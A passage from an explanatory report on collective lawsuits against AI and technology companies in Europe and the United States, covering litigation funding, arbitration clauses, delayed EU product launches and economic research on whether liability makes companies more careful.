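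Rijnhout and colleagues also found that the average number of collective actions per year seems to have fallen since the WAMCA took effect, even though it allows claims for damages and the older law did not. Dutch lawmakers had feared that foreign parties would flock to the country, so they required a close connection with the Netherlands and made opt-in the normal rule for people abroad. Rijnhout and colleagues saw no sign of such an influx. Loyens & Loeff's *5 Years Of Dutch Class Actions Under The WAMCA* (2025) adds that no court has had to dismiss a case because its connection with the country was too weak.

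This seems to contradict lawyers' descriptions of the Netherlands as a leading forum for cross-border class actions, such as the one in Freshfields' *Five years on*. Both can be true, because the many large claims filed in Amsterdam against foreign technology companies are mostly for Dutch residents, who would have a right to sue there under any system. The Dutch rules do more to attract funders and lawyers to Dutch victims' cases than to bring foreign victims to Dutch courts.

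Dutch opt-out actions can sometimes include people who live abroad. In the gold fraud case against ING and bunq, about 161 of the roughly 700 victims live in Belgium, and the Amsterdam court let them take part on an opt-out basis. The Directive requires people abroad to opt in, but only in actions that fall under it, and the WAMCA gives judges more discretion in other cases. A court could do the same in a case about AI, but opt-out is much easier to justify for a small group of known fraud victims than for millions of chatbot users across Europe.

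Organisations that want to represent users in several countries mostly file a separate claim in each. SOMI sued X in Amsterdam and Berlin, and Houthoff's *Class Action Survey Update* (2026) reports three new SOMI claims in Belgium over data protection and the EU's platform laws. The rules leave SOMI little choice but to go to each country's courts, including some that have been unfriendly, rather than bring all the users' claims in the friendliest court, as in classic forum shopping.

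### Who may pay for a claim

A lawsuit against a technology company may last ten years, and most consumer organisations can't afford one. Investors called litigation funders pay the costs in return for a share of the proceeds, and they lose their money if the claim fails. National limits on that share therefore affect where claims are worth bringing.

Suppose a case costs €3 million and has a 30% chance of success. The funder breaks even if

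*share* × *award* × 0.3 = €3 million

To receive €10 million, a funder needs an award of €40 million if it may take 25%, and €100 million under the German cap of 10%. At €100 per user and a 6% turnout, SOMI's German case against X would bring in only €66 million, so no funder would take it on those terms. The cap is meant to leave more money for consumers, but it can keep smaller cases from being brought.

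Dutch law has no fixed cap. Judges instead check that the foundation, not its funder, controls the case. The slow first phase still puts investors off, and the evaluation found that only claims with high potential returns are likely to attract funding, according to Loyens & Loeff's summary. This helps explain why Dutch privacy claims run to billions of euros. Some professionals who took part in the evaluation thought such demands make cases impossible to settle.

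Ireland has the strictest rule on third-party funding, which Mondaq reports is still prohibited there, although the Law Reform Commission has made recommendations on the subject. The first Irish representative action, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties brought against Microsoft over online advertising in 2025, therefore cannot use such funding. The ban makes Ireland one of the hardest countries in which to finance a case against the many American developers that have their European headquarters there.

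Belgium allows class actions but has few of them. Houthoff writes that observers there blame a lack of funding and of financial incentives for the organisations that could bring them.

The Court of Justice will soon consider litigation funding for the first time, according to Comte's *Litigation funding faces first review at EU's top court* (2026). Case C-431/26 comes from Portugal, where the non-profit association Ius Omnibus sued 12 banks in 2024 to win compensation for consumers harmed by a cartel. MLex's *Portuguese litigation funding dispute detailed by EU's top court* (2026) names the funder as Augusta Ventures. According to BEUC's summary, the funder may not interfere in the case and, if the association wins, will receive whatever the Portuguese court considers reasonable and equitable. But the funder also pays the association's board members, and the Portuguese judges want to know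 whether an organisation financed this way is still independent.

The banks can argue that people rarely act against whoever pays them, whatever the contract says. Ius Omnibus can reply that somebody has to pay its board, and that the judge who sets the funder's reward can correct abuses. Others could easily work around a ruling against the association based only on its board's pay. A broader ruling against funders could stop much of the litigation in Portugal and the Netherlands, including claims over AI, because few foundations have other sources of money.

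A second pending case, C-323/26, concerns Protectra, a for-profit firm. MLex reports that Protectra pooled the claims of more than 50 customers whose data was exposed in a cyberattack and sued in its own name. The Court will decide whether EU privacy law permits this business model. If it does, the model could become an alternative for users whose claims are too varied for a German redress action.

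The Commission has decided against EU-wide rules on litigation funders for now. It announced this on 18 November 2025, according to *No tailored EU regulation for litigation funding*, a page by Deminor, a litigation funder that welcomes light regulation. Two months later, BusinessEurope's *Joint Statement on Third Party Litigation Funding* (2026) warned on behalf of business groups that differing national rules create risks of forum shopping. The calculation above supports that warning. It also suggests that a low common cap would reduce forum shopping mainly by making claims unprofitable everywhere.

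### What users agree to

Companies have less control than claimants over where lawsuits are filed, but they write the contracts. Under an arbitration clause, the user agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Under a class waiver, the user agrees not to join a class action. The table compares the consumer terms for American users at the end of 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so some details may have changed.

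| Service | Contract with | Arbitration | Class waiver | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | yes, unless the user opts out within 30 days | yes | California |
| Character.AI | Character Technologies, Inc. | yes | yes | California |
| Grok on X | X Corp. | no | yes | Texas |
| Claude | Anthropic PBC | no | no | California |
| Gemini | Google LLC | no | no | California |
| Facebook | Meta Platforms, Inc. | no | no | California |

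An American who signs an arbitration clause with a class waiver can usually bring only an individual claim. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to respect arbitration agreements. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied it to a couple who had been charged $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California's courts had refused to enforce class waivers in contracts like theirs because the waivers let companies keep small sums taken from many people. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law overrides California's rule.

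Most of the American cases in earlier sections avoided this obstacle because no such clause applied. Facebook's terms did not require arbitration, and the writers who sued Anthropic and the people in Clearview's database had never signed a contract covering the copying. The successful American class actions are therefore a selective sample. Users who feel misled by ChatGPT's advertising would have a much harder time suing than Apple's customers did over Siri.

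Arbitration can also affect injury claims. A mother told the Senate in September 2025 that Character.AI had pushed her family towards arbitration on the basis of terms her son had accepted at 15. American law generally lets minors cancel contracts, which weakens the company's case for arbitration, but a family may have to argue the point for months.

### Why the same clause fails in Europe

European consumer law blocks these clauses in several ways. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms lists compulsory arbitration among its examples of terms that may be unfair, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. Brussels Ia invalidates most agreements made before a dispute in which consumers give up their home courts. Companies may choose the governing law, but consumers keep the mandatory protections of the country where they live. Qualified entities and German associations have not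 signed the terms, so a waiver does not bind them when they seek an injunction.

In their European terms, Google and Meta promise that consumers can rely on the law of their own country and sue in its courts. Contracting through an Irish company therefore gives a developer only limited protection. It makes Dublin the natural place for an EU-wide claim, but it doesn't stop a Dutch foundation from suing in Amsterdam on behalf of Dutch users.

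### Mass arbitration

American claimants' lawyers have used arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them. Many clauses require the company to pay most of the arbitrator's fees, because a consumer could otherwise argue that arbitration is too expensive. If a law firm files thousands of individual demands at once, the company owes thousands of fees before an arbitrator has considered any claim.

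In 2019, 6,250 couriers for the food delivery company DoorDash demanded arbitration over their employment status. The company's fees were $1,900 per courier, or almost $12 million in total. It refused to pay and asked to resolve the dispute through a class settlement instead. Judge William Alsup, who later handled the authors' case against Anthropic, ordered it to arbitrate with more than 5,000 of the couriers. Amazon received about 75,000 arbitration demands from owners of its Echo speakers, who complained that the Alexa assistant had recorded them. In 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause and let customers sue in court.

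Companies have since rewritten their arbitration clauses. Under OpenAI's terms, if 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider handles them in batches of up to 50. At DoorDash's rate, 10,000 separate claims would cost OpenAI $19 million in fees. If each batch of 50 incurred only one fee, the total would be $380,000, which would remove most of the pressure to settle.

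In October 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's mass arbitration procedure, partly because decisions in a few test cases would have bound customers who had no chance to take part. OpenAI's batches seem less vulnerable to that objection because each group gets its own hearing.

Mass arbitration works only when each claim is large enough to justify finding and signing up the client, so it resembles an opt-in procedure. If each person loses $7, the amount Apple paid for each owner in the Siri settlement, an effective class waiver makes a company nearly immune from private claims.

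### Products that reached Europe late

A company can also keep a product out of a country. The table lists well-known AI launches between 2023 and 2025 and the reasons companies or regulators gave at the time for delaying them.

| Product | United States | EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Regulators' request to pause training on European posts |
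| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | withheld | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act (DMA) |
| Apple's live translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | DMA |

None of these explanations mentions collective claims, but companies rarely admit to fearing lawsuits. "Regulatory uncertainty" could also include the risk of such claims, because consumers can base them on the GDPR and the DMA.

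The timing of Apple Intelligence's EU launch suggests that the DMA, rather than fear of consumer claims, delayed it on iPhones. It became available on Macs in the EU in October 2024, five months before it reached European iPhones. Mac and iPhone buyers have much the same rights if the software disappoints them or misuses their data, so fear of consumer claims would have delayed both. The DMA, however, applied to the iPhone's operating system and not to the Mac's. The possible DMA fine was also large compared with consumer claims. It can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, about $39 billion for Apple at the time. CMS put the total demanded, not awarded, in all opt-out claims filed in the Netherlands over nine years at some €36 billion.

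The companies in the table held their products back from the whole EU, where the same regulations apply. The location of these delays is also hard to explain by fear of mass claims, because a company worried about Dutch foundations would withhold its product from the Netherlands and Portugal and sell it in Finland.

Regulation may not be the whole explanation either. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached both the EU and Britain in February 2025, eleven weeks after its American launch, although the DMA does not apply in Britain. Companies can also use delays as a bargaining tool. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the feature would have shut out competitors. In September 2025 Apple called for the DMA's repeal and cited delayed features among its reasons.

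Sony's robot dog and Google's face alerts in Illinois are still the clearest examples of companies withholding a product because individuals could sue. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, but its case is different because regulators had already fined it and ordered it to stop.

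## What research says about lawsuits and company caution

Sony kept a robot dog out of Illinois because people there can sue over face scans, and Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats after several families had sued. In most such cases, a regulator or bad press was also pushing the company toward caution, so one company's example can't show whether lawsuits make companies careful. Economists have studied larger datasets, mainly on American medical device makers, and found that lawsuits tend to make products safer and delay new ones. The delays are usually limited to the kind of product people are suing over.

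### Why paying for harm should make a company careful

A company deciding how much to spend on safety compares the cost with what it could lose if something goes wrong. Harm to other people counts only if the company has to pay for it. Economists call harm that a company can ignore an externality, and liability is one way to make the company pay for it.

Customers can put some pressure on companies to be careful without going to court, by leaving. That doesn't work if they can't see the danger, as with Volkswagen's emissions software, or if the victims aren't customers, as with the people in Clearview's facial recognition database.

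The theory holds only if injured people bring claims, damages match the harm, and the company can foresee the harm and pay the damages. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell discussed most of these conditions in 1984, when he compared liability with safety regulation.

The conditions about claims and damages depend on each other. If a company will have to compensate only one in twenty of the people it harms, ordinary damages make it pay for a twentieth of the harm. To make it pay for everything, a court would have to award

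damages = loss ÷ chance of having to pay

If a company has only a 5% chance of having to pay for a €100 loss, damages must be €2,000 for its expected payment to equal the loss. This is the best argument for statutory damages far above anyone's real loss. But an opt-out class action already brings nearly everyone into the case, so damages no longer need to be multiplied. Illinois has both high statutory damages and opt-out class actions, so companies could pay much more than the harm they caused if they didn't settle at a steep discount, as Facebook did.

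Lawyers respond to the size of potential damages. After Illinois limited damages to one violation per person, biometric privacy filings fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to figures from the law firm Duane Morris in TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. The firm, which defends companies in class actions, thinks the old rule encouraged lawsuits that had little to do with real harm. The drop alone can't confirm that, because lawyers may also have abandoned sound claims, and some employers may have started asking for consent by then.

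A jury that has seen an injury may think the danger was obvious even if nobody could have predicted it, which is a particular problem for new technology. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, cite experiments by Kip Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If courts treat AI this way, the developer of a driving system that causes fewer accidents than people do could still pay more in damages than a careless carmaker.

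Software companies can also fix their products after launch. In a 2012 model by Chen and Hua, which Galasso and Luo summarise, a company can invest in safety before sale or fix problems afterwards. Stricter liability gives it a reason to do more of both, but up to a point the net effect is less investment before sale. A chatbot developer can update its model quickly, so it has more reason to rely on later fixes than a maker of hip implants, which cannot easily fix a device already in a patient.

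### The European dispute over funded claims

In *The incentive structure of litigation finance* (2026), Morell and Schellenberg of Goethe University Frankfurt apply the theory to mass claims funded by investors. In the abstract, they call this funding indispensable for collective redress, and collective redress indispensable for making companies bear the harm they cause. They oppose new EU rules on funders. BEUC, whose member organisations bring such claims, lists the paper among its recommended reading.

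Their argument is partly about precedent. Suppose 10,000 users each have a €500 claim that turns on the same legal question. The first user to sue has €500 at stake, but the company has €5 million at stake because the other 9,999 will rely on the ruling. The company will therefore spend far more on the case than the user can. If one organisation holds all the claims, it also has €5 million at stake and can afford equally good lawyers. A funder supplies the money, spreads the risk over many cases and monitors the lawyers, whose interests may differ from the users'.

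In *Regulating Third-Party Litigation Funding?*, a post for the Oxford law faculty, Morell and Schellenberg also answer the usual objections. They don't expect a flood of weak lawsuits, because European claimants lack American-style access to the company's files, losers pay the winner's costs, and recruiting claimants one by one is expensive. Funders also avoid weak cases because they lose their investment if a case fails. On innovation, they argue that companies that can leave others to pay for their mistakes probably already sell too many harmful products.

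These replies fit Germany better than the Netherlands or Portugal, where a foundation or association can include a whole population without recruiting anyone. The new product liability rules will also give claimants more access to company documents. Calling funding "indispensable" seems too strong, since the German federation vzbv won Volkswagen owners a settlement without a commercial funder, and Offlimits obtained its order over Grok without claiming any damages. Funding matters most for large, expensive claims for money. Morell and Schellenberg expect funders to choose cases with very similar claims, which suggests that few would pay for claims over chatbots and mental illness.

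*Third-Party Involvement in Litigation* (Pelled, 2024) uses an economic model and reaches a less favourable conclusion about outside funding of lawsuits. Such funding can correct a shortage of lawsuits where claimants lack money, but depending on the contract, it can also lead to too much spending on litigation and distort settlement decisions.

Business groups are more worried, though they don't all want the same thing. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, acknowledges in *Third Party Litigation Funding* (2024) that funders play a useful role and asks for regulation instead of a ban. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Analysis of TPLF Funding in the European Collective Redress* urges the EU to make claimants disclose funding agreements to the court. Both groups speak for companies that would be defendants. Morell and Schellenberg object that disclosure would show a defendant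 when the funding runs out, so the defendant could increase the pressure just before then.

Erixon, Guinea and colleagues (2025) collected 373 collective actions from 23 EU countries for *The Impact of Increased Mass Litigation in Europe*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE. The European Justice Forum, a business coalition, commissioned the paper. They estimate that growth in such cases could cost businesses between €28.3 billion and €84.8 billion and reduce the market value of the EU's most innovative companies by €15.5 billion to €46.5 billion.

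The authors produced these figures by taking estimates of what private lawsuits cost in the United States and assuming that Europe would experience 10%, 20% or 30% of the effect. The highest figure is three times the lowest because of those assumed percentages. The authors concede that they don't know how closely Europe will resemble the United States, and they write that "no one really knows" the economic consequences. A payment to injured consumers is a cost to the company but not a loss to society, and the scenarios put no value on harm that lawsuits prevent.

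Their better argument is that adding American-style lawsuits to European regulation could make a company pay twice for the same mistake, first to the regulator and then to consumers. American companies face harsh lawsuits but relatively loose rules, while European companies already face detailed rules and regulators. An AI developer that has misused personal data could end up paying twice, because a GDPR fine can reach 4% of worldwide turnover and does not reduce what users can claim. This has not happened so far. Clearview, for example, has apparently paid neither its European fines nor any compensation.

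The complaint that lawyers profit most relies partly on Chamber of Progress' *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (2023), a study of lawsuits under the Illinois biometric law. Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) describes Chamber of Progress as a big tech industry group. In eight settlements with consumers, each law firm received $11.5 million on average per case and each individual $506. These figures compare the fee for an entire case with one person's share. In Facebook's settlement, users as a group were due roughly $550 million of the $650 million fund.

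Who receives the money matters little for deterrence, as long as the company has to pay it. High lawyers' fees weaken deterrence if they tempt lawyers to accept a low settlement, because the company then pays less than it should.

### Seven years of lawsuits over medical devices

Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. They measured new products by counting each company's applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each type of device. They matched these counts with large groups of injury lawsuits, each assigned by federal courts to one judge, as courts have done with the social media cases. The data cover 37 such groups, 16 sued companies and 215,483 individual cases.

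The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While they were pending, a sued company was about 40% less likely to apply for a new device of the type in dispute. Competitors that made the same type of device but had not been sued also applied less often, with a drop about half as large. Other types of device were unaffected, even closely related ones, and the companies filed as many patents as before. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

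A company with a faulty device might have launched fewer products even if nobody had sued, so the authors needed lawsuits that depended on something other than the fault. Two quirks of American regulation helped:

- From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let makers of certain devices report injuries and malfunctions in summary form, and it kept these reports out of its public database. About 5.8 million reports went unseen. Only the public reports made lawsuits more likely, so some devices escaped litigation because lawyers couldn't find the evidence.
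- In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that devices which had passed the FDA's strictest review were largely exempt from injury claims under state law. Lawsuits over those devices fell, while comparable devices with a lighter review remained exposed.

Both comparisons confirmed that lawsuits reduce new products, and both gave a larger effect than 40%.

The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reported deaths and injuries, and a smaller share of the reports about them were serious. Companies also shifted research towards safety, but only while the lawsuits lasted. Galasso and Luo don't know how many patients used each device, so a device could look safer because doctors used it less often or avoided using it on the sickest patients. The evidence that lawsuits slow new products is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make products safer.

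The finding about hidden reports may be the most useful one for AI. Lawyers find cases where the public can see the injuries. No public American database records harm from chatbots as the FDA's does for medical devices, and the conversations are on the developer's servers. Some families could read a dead relative's messages because they had the phone, but a developer whose product makes people slightly more depressed may never be sued.

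The 40% figure is harder to apply to chatbot developers. Device makers need the FDA's approval or clearance for most of the products in the study. Their lawyers also often advise against redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because a jury may take the change as an admission that the old design was defective. Chatbot developers don't need such permission and can't wait seven years to replace a model. OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products while families were suing them. The effect on chatbot developers may still be narrow, as it was in the study. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended chats for minors but kept them for adults.

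### When the supplier pays for a bankrupt customer

An earlier wave of lawsuits, over jaw implants, did far more damage to innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of the implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients instead sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had plenty of money. In response, DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling implant materials.

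Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints, fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the cost of injuries those devices might have caused.

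Researchers name artificial intelligence as a field where the same thing could happen, and parts of the pattern have already appeared. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Garcia's lawyers had also sued Google. The Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI and Stability AI partly over pictures allegedly made with other companies' apps.

DuPont could give up implants easily because they were a tiny part of its business. Selling access to models is a large part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, so neither is likely to stop. But a developer could refuse customers in fields that bring in little revenue and many lawsuits, such as companion apps or advice on medication. Some of those customers would be reckless, but others might be building something useful. Most of them could switch to a model with downloadable weights, whose developer has no control over what they do with it.

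Lawsuits can also create demand for safer technology. Between 1985 and 2005, many American states made it harder to sue doctors or limited what patients could win. Two economists linked patents to the inventors' home states, according to a Cato Institute brief. States that had cut doctors' liability then produced 14% fewer medical device patents, Crotti (2016) reports in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* The drop was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Doctors who fear lawsuits apparently buy equipment that helps them avoid mistakes. Hospitals and employers that are liable for AI errors might likewise pay more for a reliable system, which would reward careful developers without anyone suing them.

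### Class actions by shareholders

*Attracting the Sharks* (Kempf and Spalt, 2020) studied class actions in which shareholders accuse a company of misleading them. It covered listed American companies from 1996 to 2011 and counted a lawsuit as weak if a judge later dismissed it. In an average year, a company had a 1% chance of facing a weak lawsuit. The chance was about a third higher for companies whose recent patents were one standard deviation more valuable than usual. Spending on research made no difference, so successful innovation, rather than experimenting itself, attracted weak lawsuits.

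When someone filed a weak lawsuit, the company's shares lost 2.1% within about a week, or $109 million on average. The shares recovered at most a third of this after the dismissal, usually more than two years later. Expected settlements explain little of the loss. The average settlement was $27 million and 56% of cases were not dismissed, so the expected payment was about $15 million. Kempf and Spalt attribute most of the rest to damaged reputation and managers' lost time.

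The researchers then tested whether companies adapt. Federal appeals judges appointed by Democratic presidents tend to rule less favourably for business, and judges die or retire for reasons unrelated to local companies' research. One additional Democratic appointee on a three-judge panel led companies in the region to file 14% fewer patents after five years.

That finding is less secure than the share price results because the same judges also decide cases on employment, pollution and consumer protection, any of which could affect a company's plans. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the threat of weak lawsuits from that of justified ones.

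The share prices suggest that a lawsuit costs a company much more than the settlement, so calculations based only on payouts understate the pressure on AI developers. But this pressure encourages care only if careful companies face less of it. Shares fell by 3.6% after a lawsuit with better prospects and by 2.1% after a weak one. By this rough measure, a company that had done nothing wrong avoided less than half of the loss. The result also comes from lawsuits over misleading investors, which have no direct connection with product safety.

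### The right to sue after a data breach

Lawsuits over stolen data are closer to the privacy claims against Facebook and X. Every American state requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data, but only some let those people sue, and the states introduced their laws in different years. Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) used these differences in *Fool Me Twice?*, which covers 4,622 organisations that had already reported one breach between 2005 and 2016 and compares each with itself before and after its state's law changed.

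Organisations reported fewer further breaches where people could sue. Exemptions, for instance for encrypted data, had no reliable effect. The reduction linked to the right to sue is reported as up to 50%, but its direction is more credible than its size. The 50% comes from dividing the estimated reduction of 0.054 breaches a year by 0.108, the level the model predicts without any of the rules. The actual average in the data was only 0.036. The reduction also shrinks to 0.039 after allowing for a general trend over time.

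The data include only breaches that became public. An organisation that expects a lawsuit has more reason to secure its systems, but also more reason to keep quiet about a breach. More than nine in ten breaches occurred at smaller businesses or local organisations such as hospitals, which may have neglected simple precautions. A large AI developer has probably taken those precautions already, so the threat of lawsuits may change its behaviour less.

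### What insurers and annual reports reveal about AI

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because a company with full cover doesn't pay for its own mistakes. It can also strengthen that effect if the insurer charges careless customers more or insists on safety measures. The insurer can only do this if it can estimate the risk.

Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. Anthropic's settlement with authors was $1.5 billion, five times that figure. The newspaper also reported that both companies were considering setting aside investors' money for claims. In November it reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which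 drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

A developer without insurance bears the whole loss, so it has a stronger incentive to be careful, as long as it has the money to pay. If a small company building on someone else's model has no insurance, a single lawsuit may end the business and leave the victims with nothing.

Companies' reports to investors are weaker evidence. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a material risk from AI in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Most of these companies use AI but don't develop it. American law protects companies from some shareholder lawsuits if they have warned investors, so a company has reason to list a risk even if it does nothing about it.

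### Harm larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it has. If an accident would cause harm *H* with probability *p*, and the company is worth *W*, the most it can expect to pay is

*p* × the smaller of *H* and *W*

Suppose a developer is worth €100 billion, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a disaster that costs €2 trillion. The expected harm is €2 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only €100 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that removes the risk for €500 million a year would save society money, but the developer's owners would lose money on it. Better procedures for mass claims wouldn't change this, even if every victim sued and won.

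A company's potential damages can exceed what it can pay even without a disaster. Clearview already faced minimum damages in Illinois far above its value, so nobody could have made it pay for an extra million scans.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in 2024. When a developer's carelessness causes a smaller harm that it can pay for but could have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the example, a developer that paid now for its share of the €2 billion a year would have a reason to buy the safeguard.

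A jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, with experts on each side giving very different numbers. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and German courts don't award them at all. For companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause, Shavell proposed regulation before an accident as well as lawsuits afterwards.
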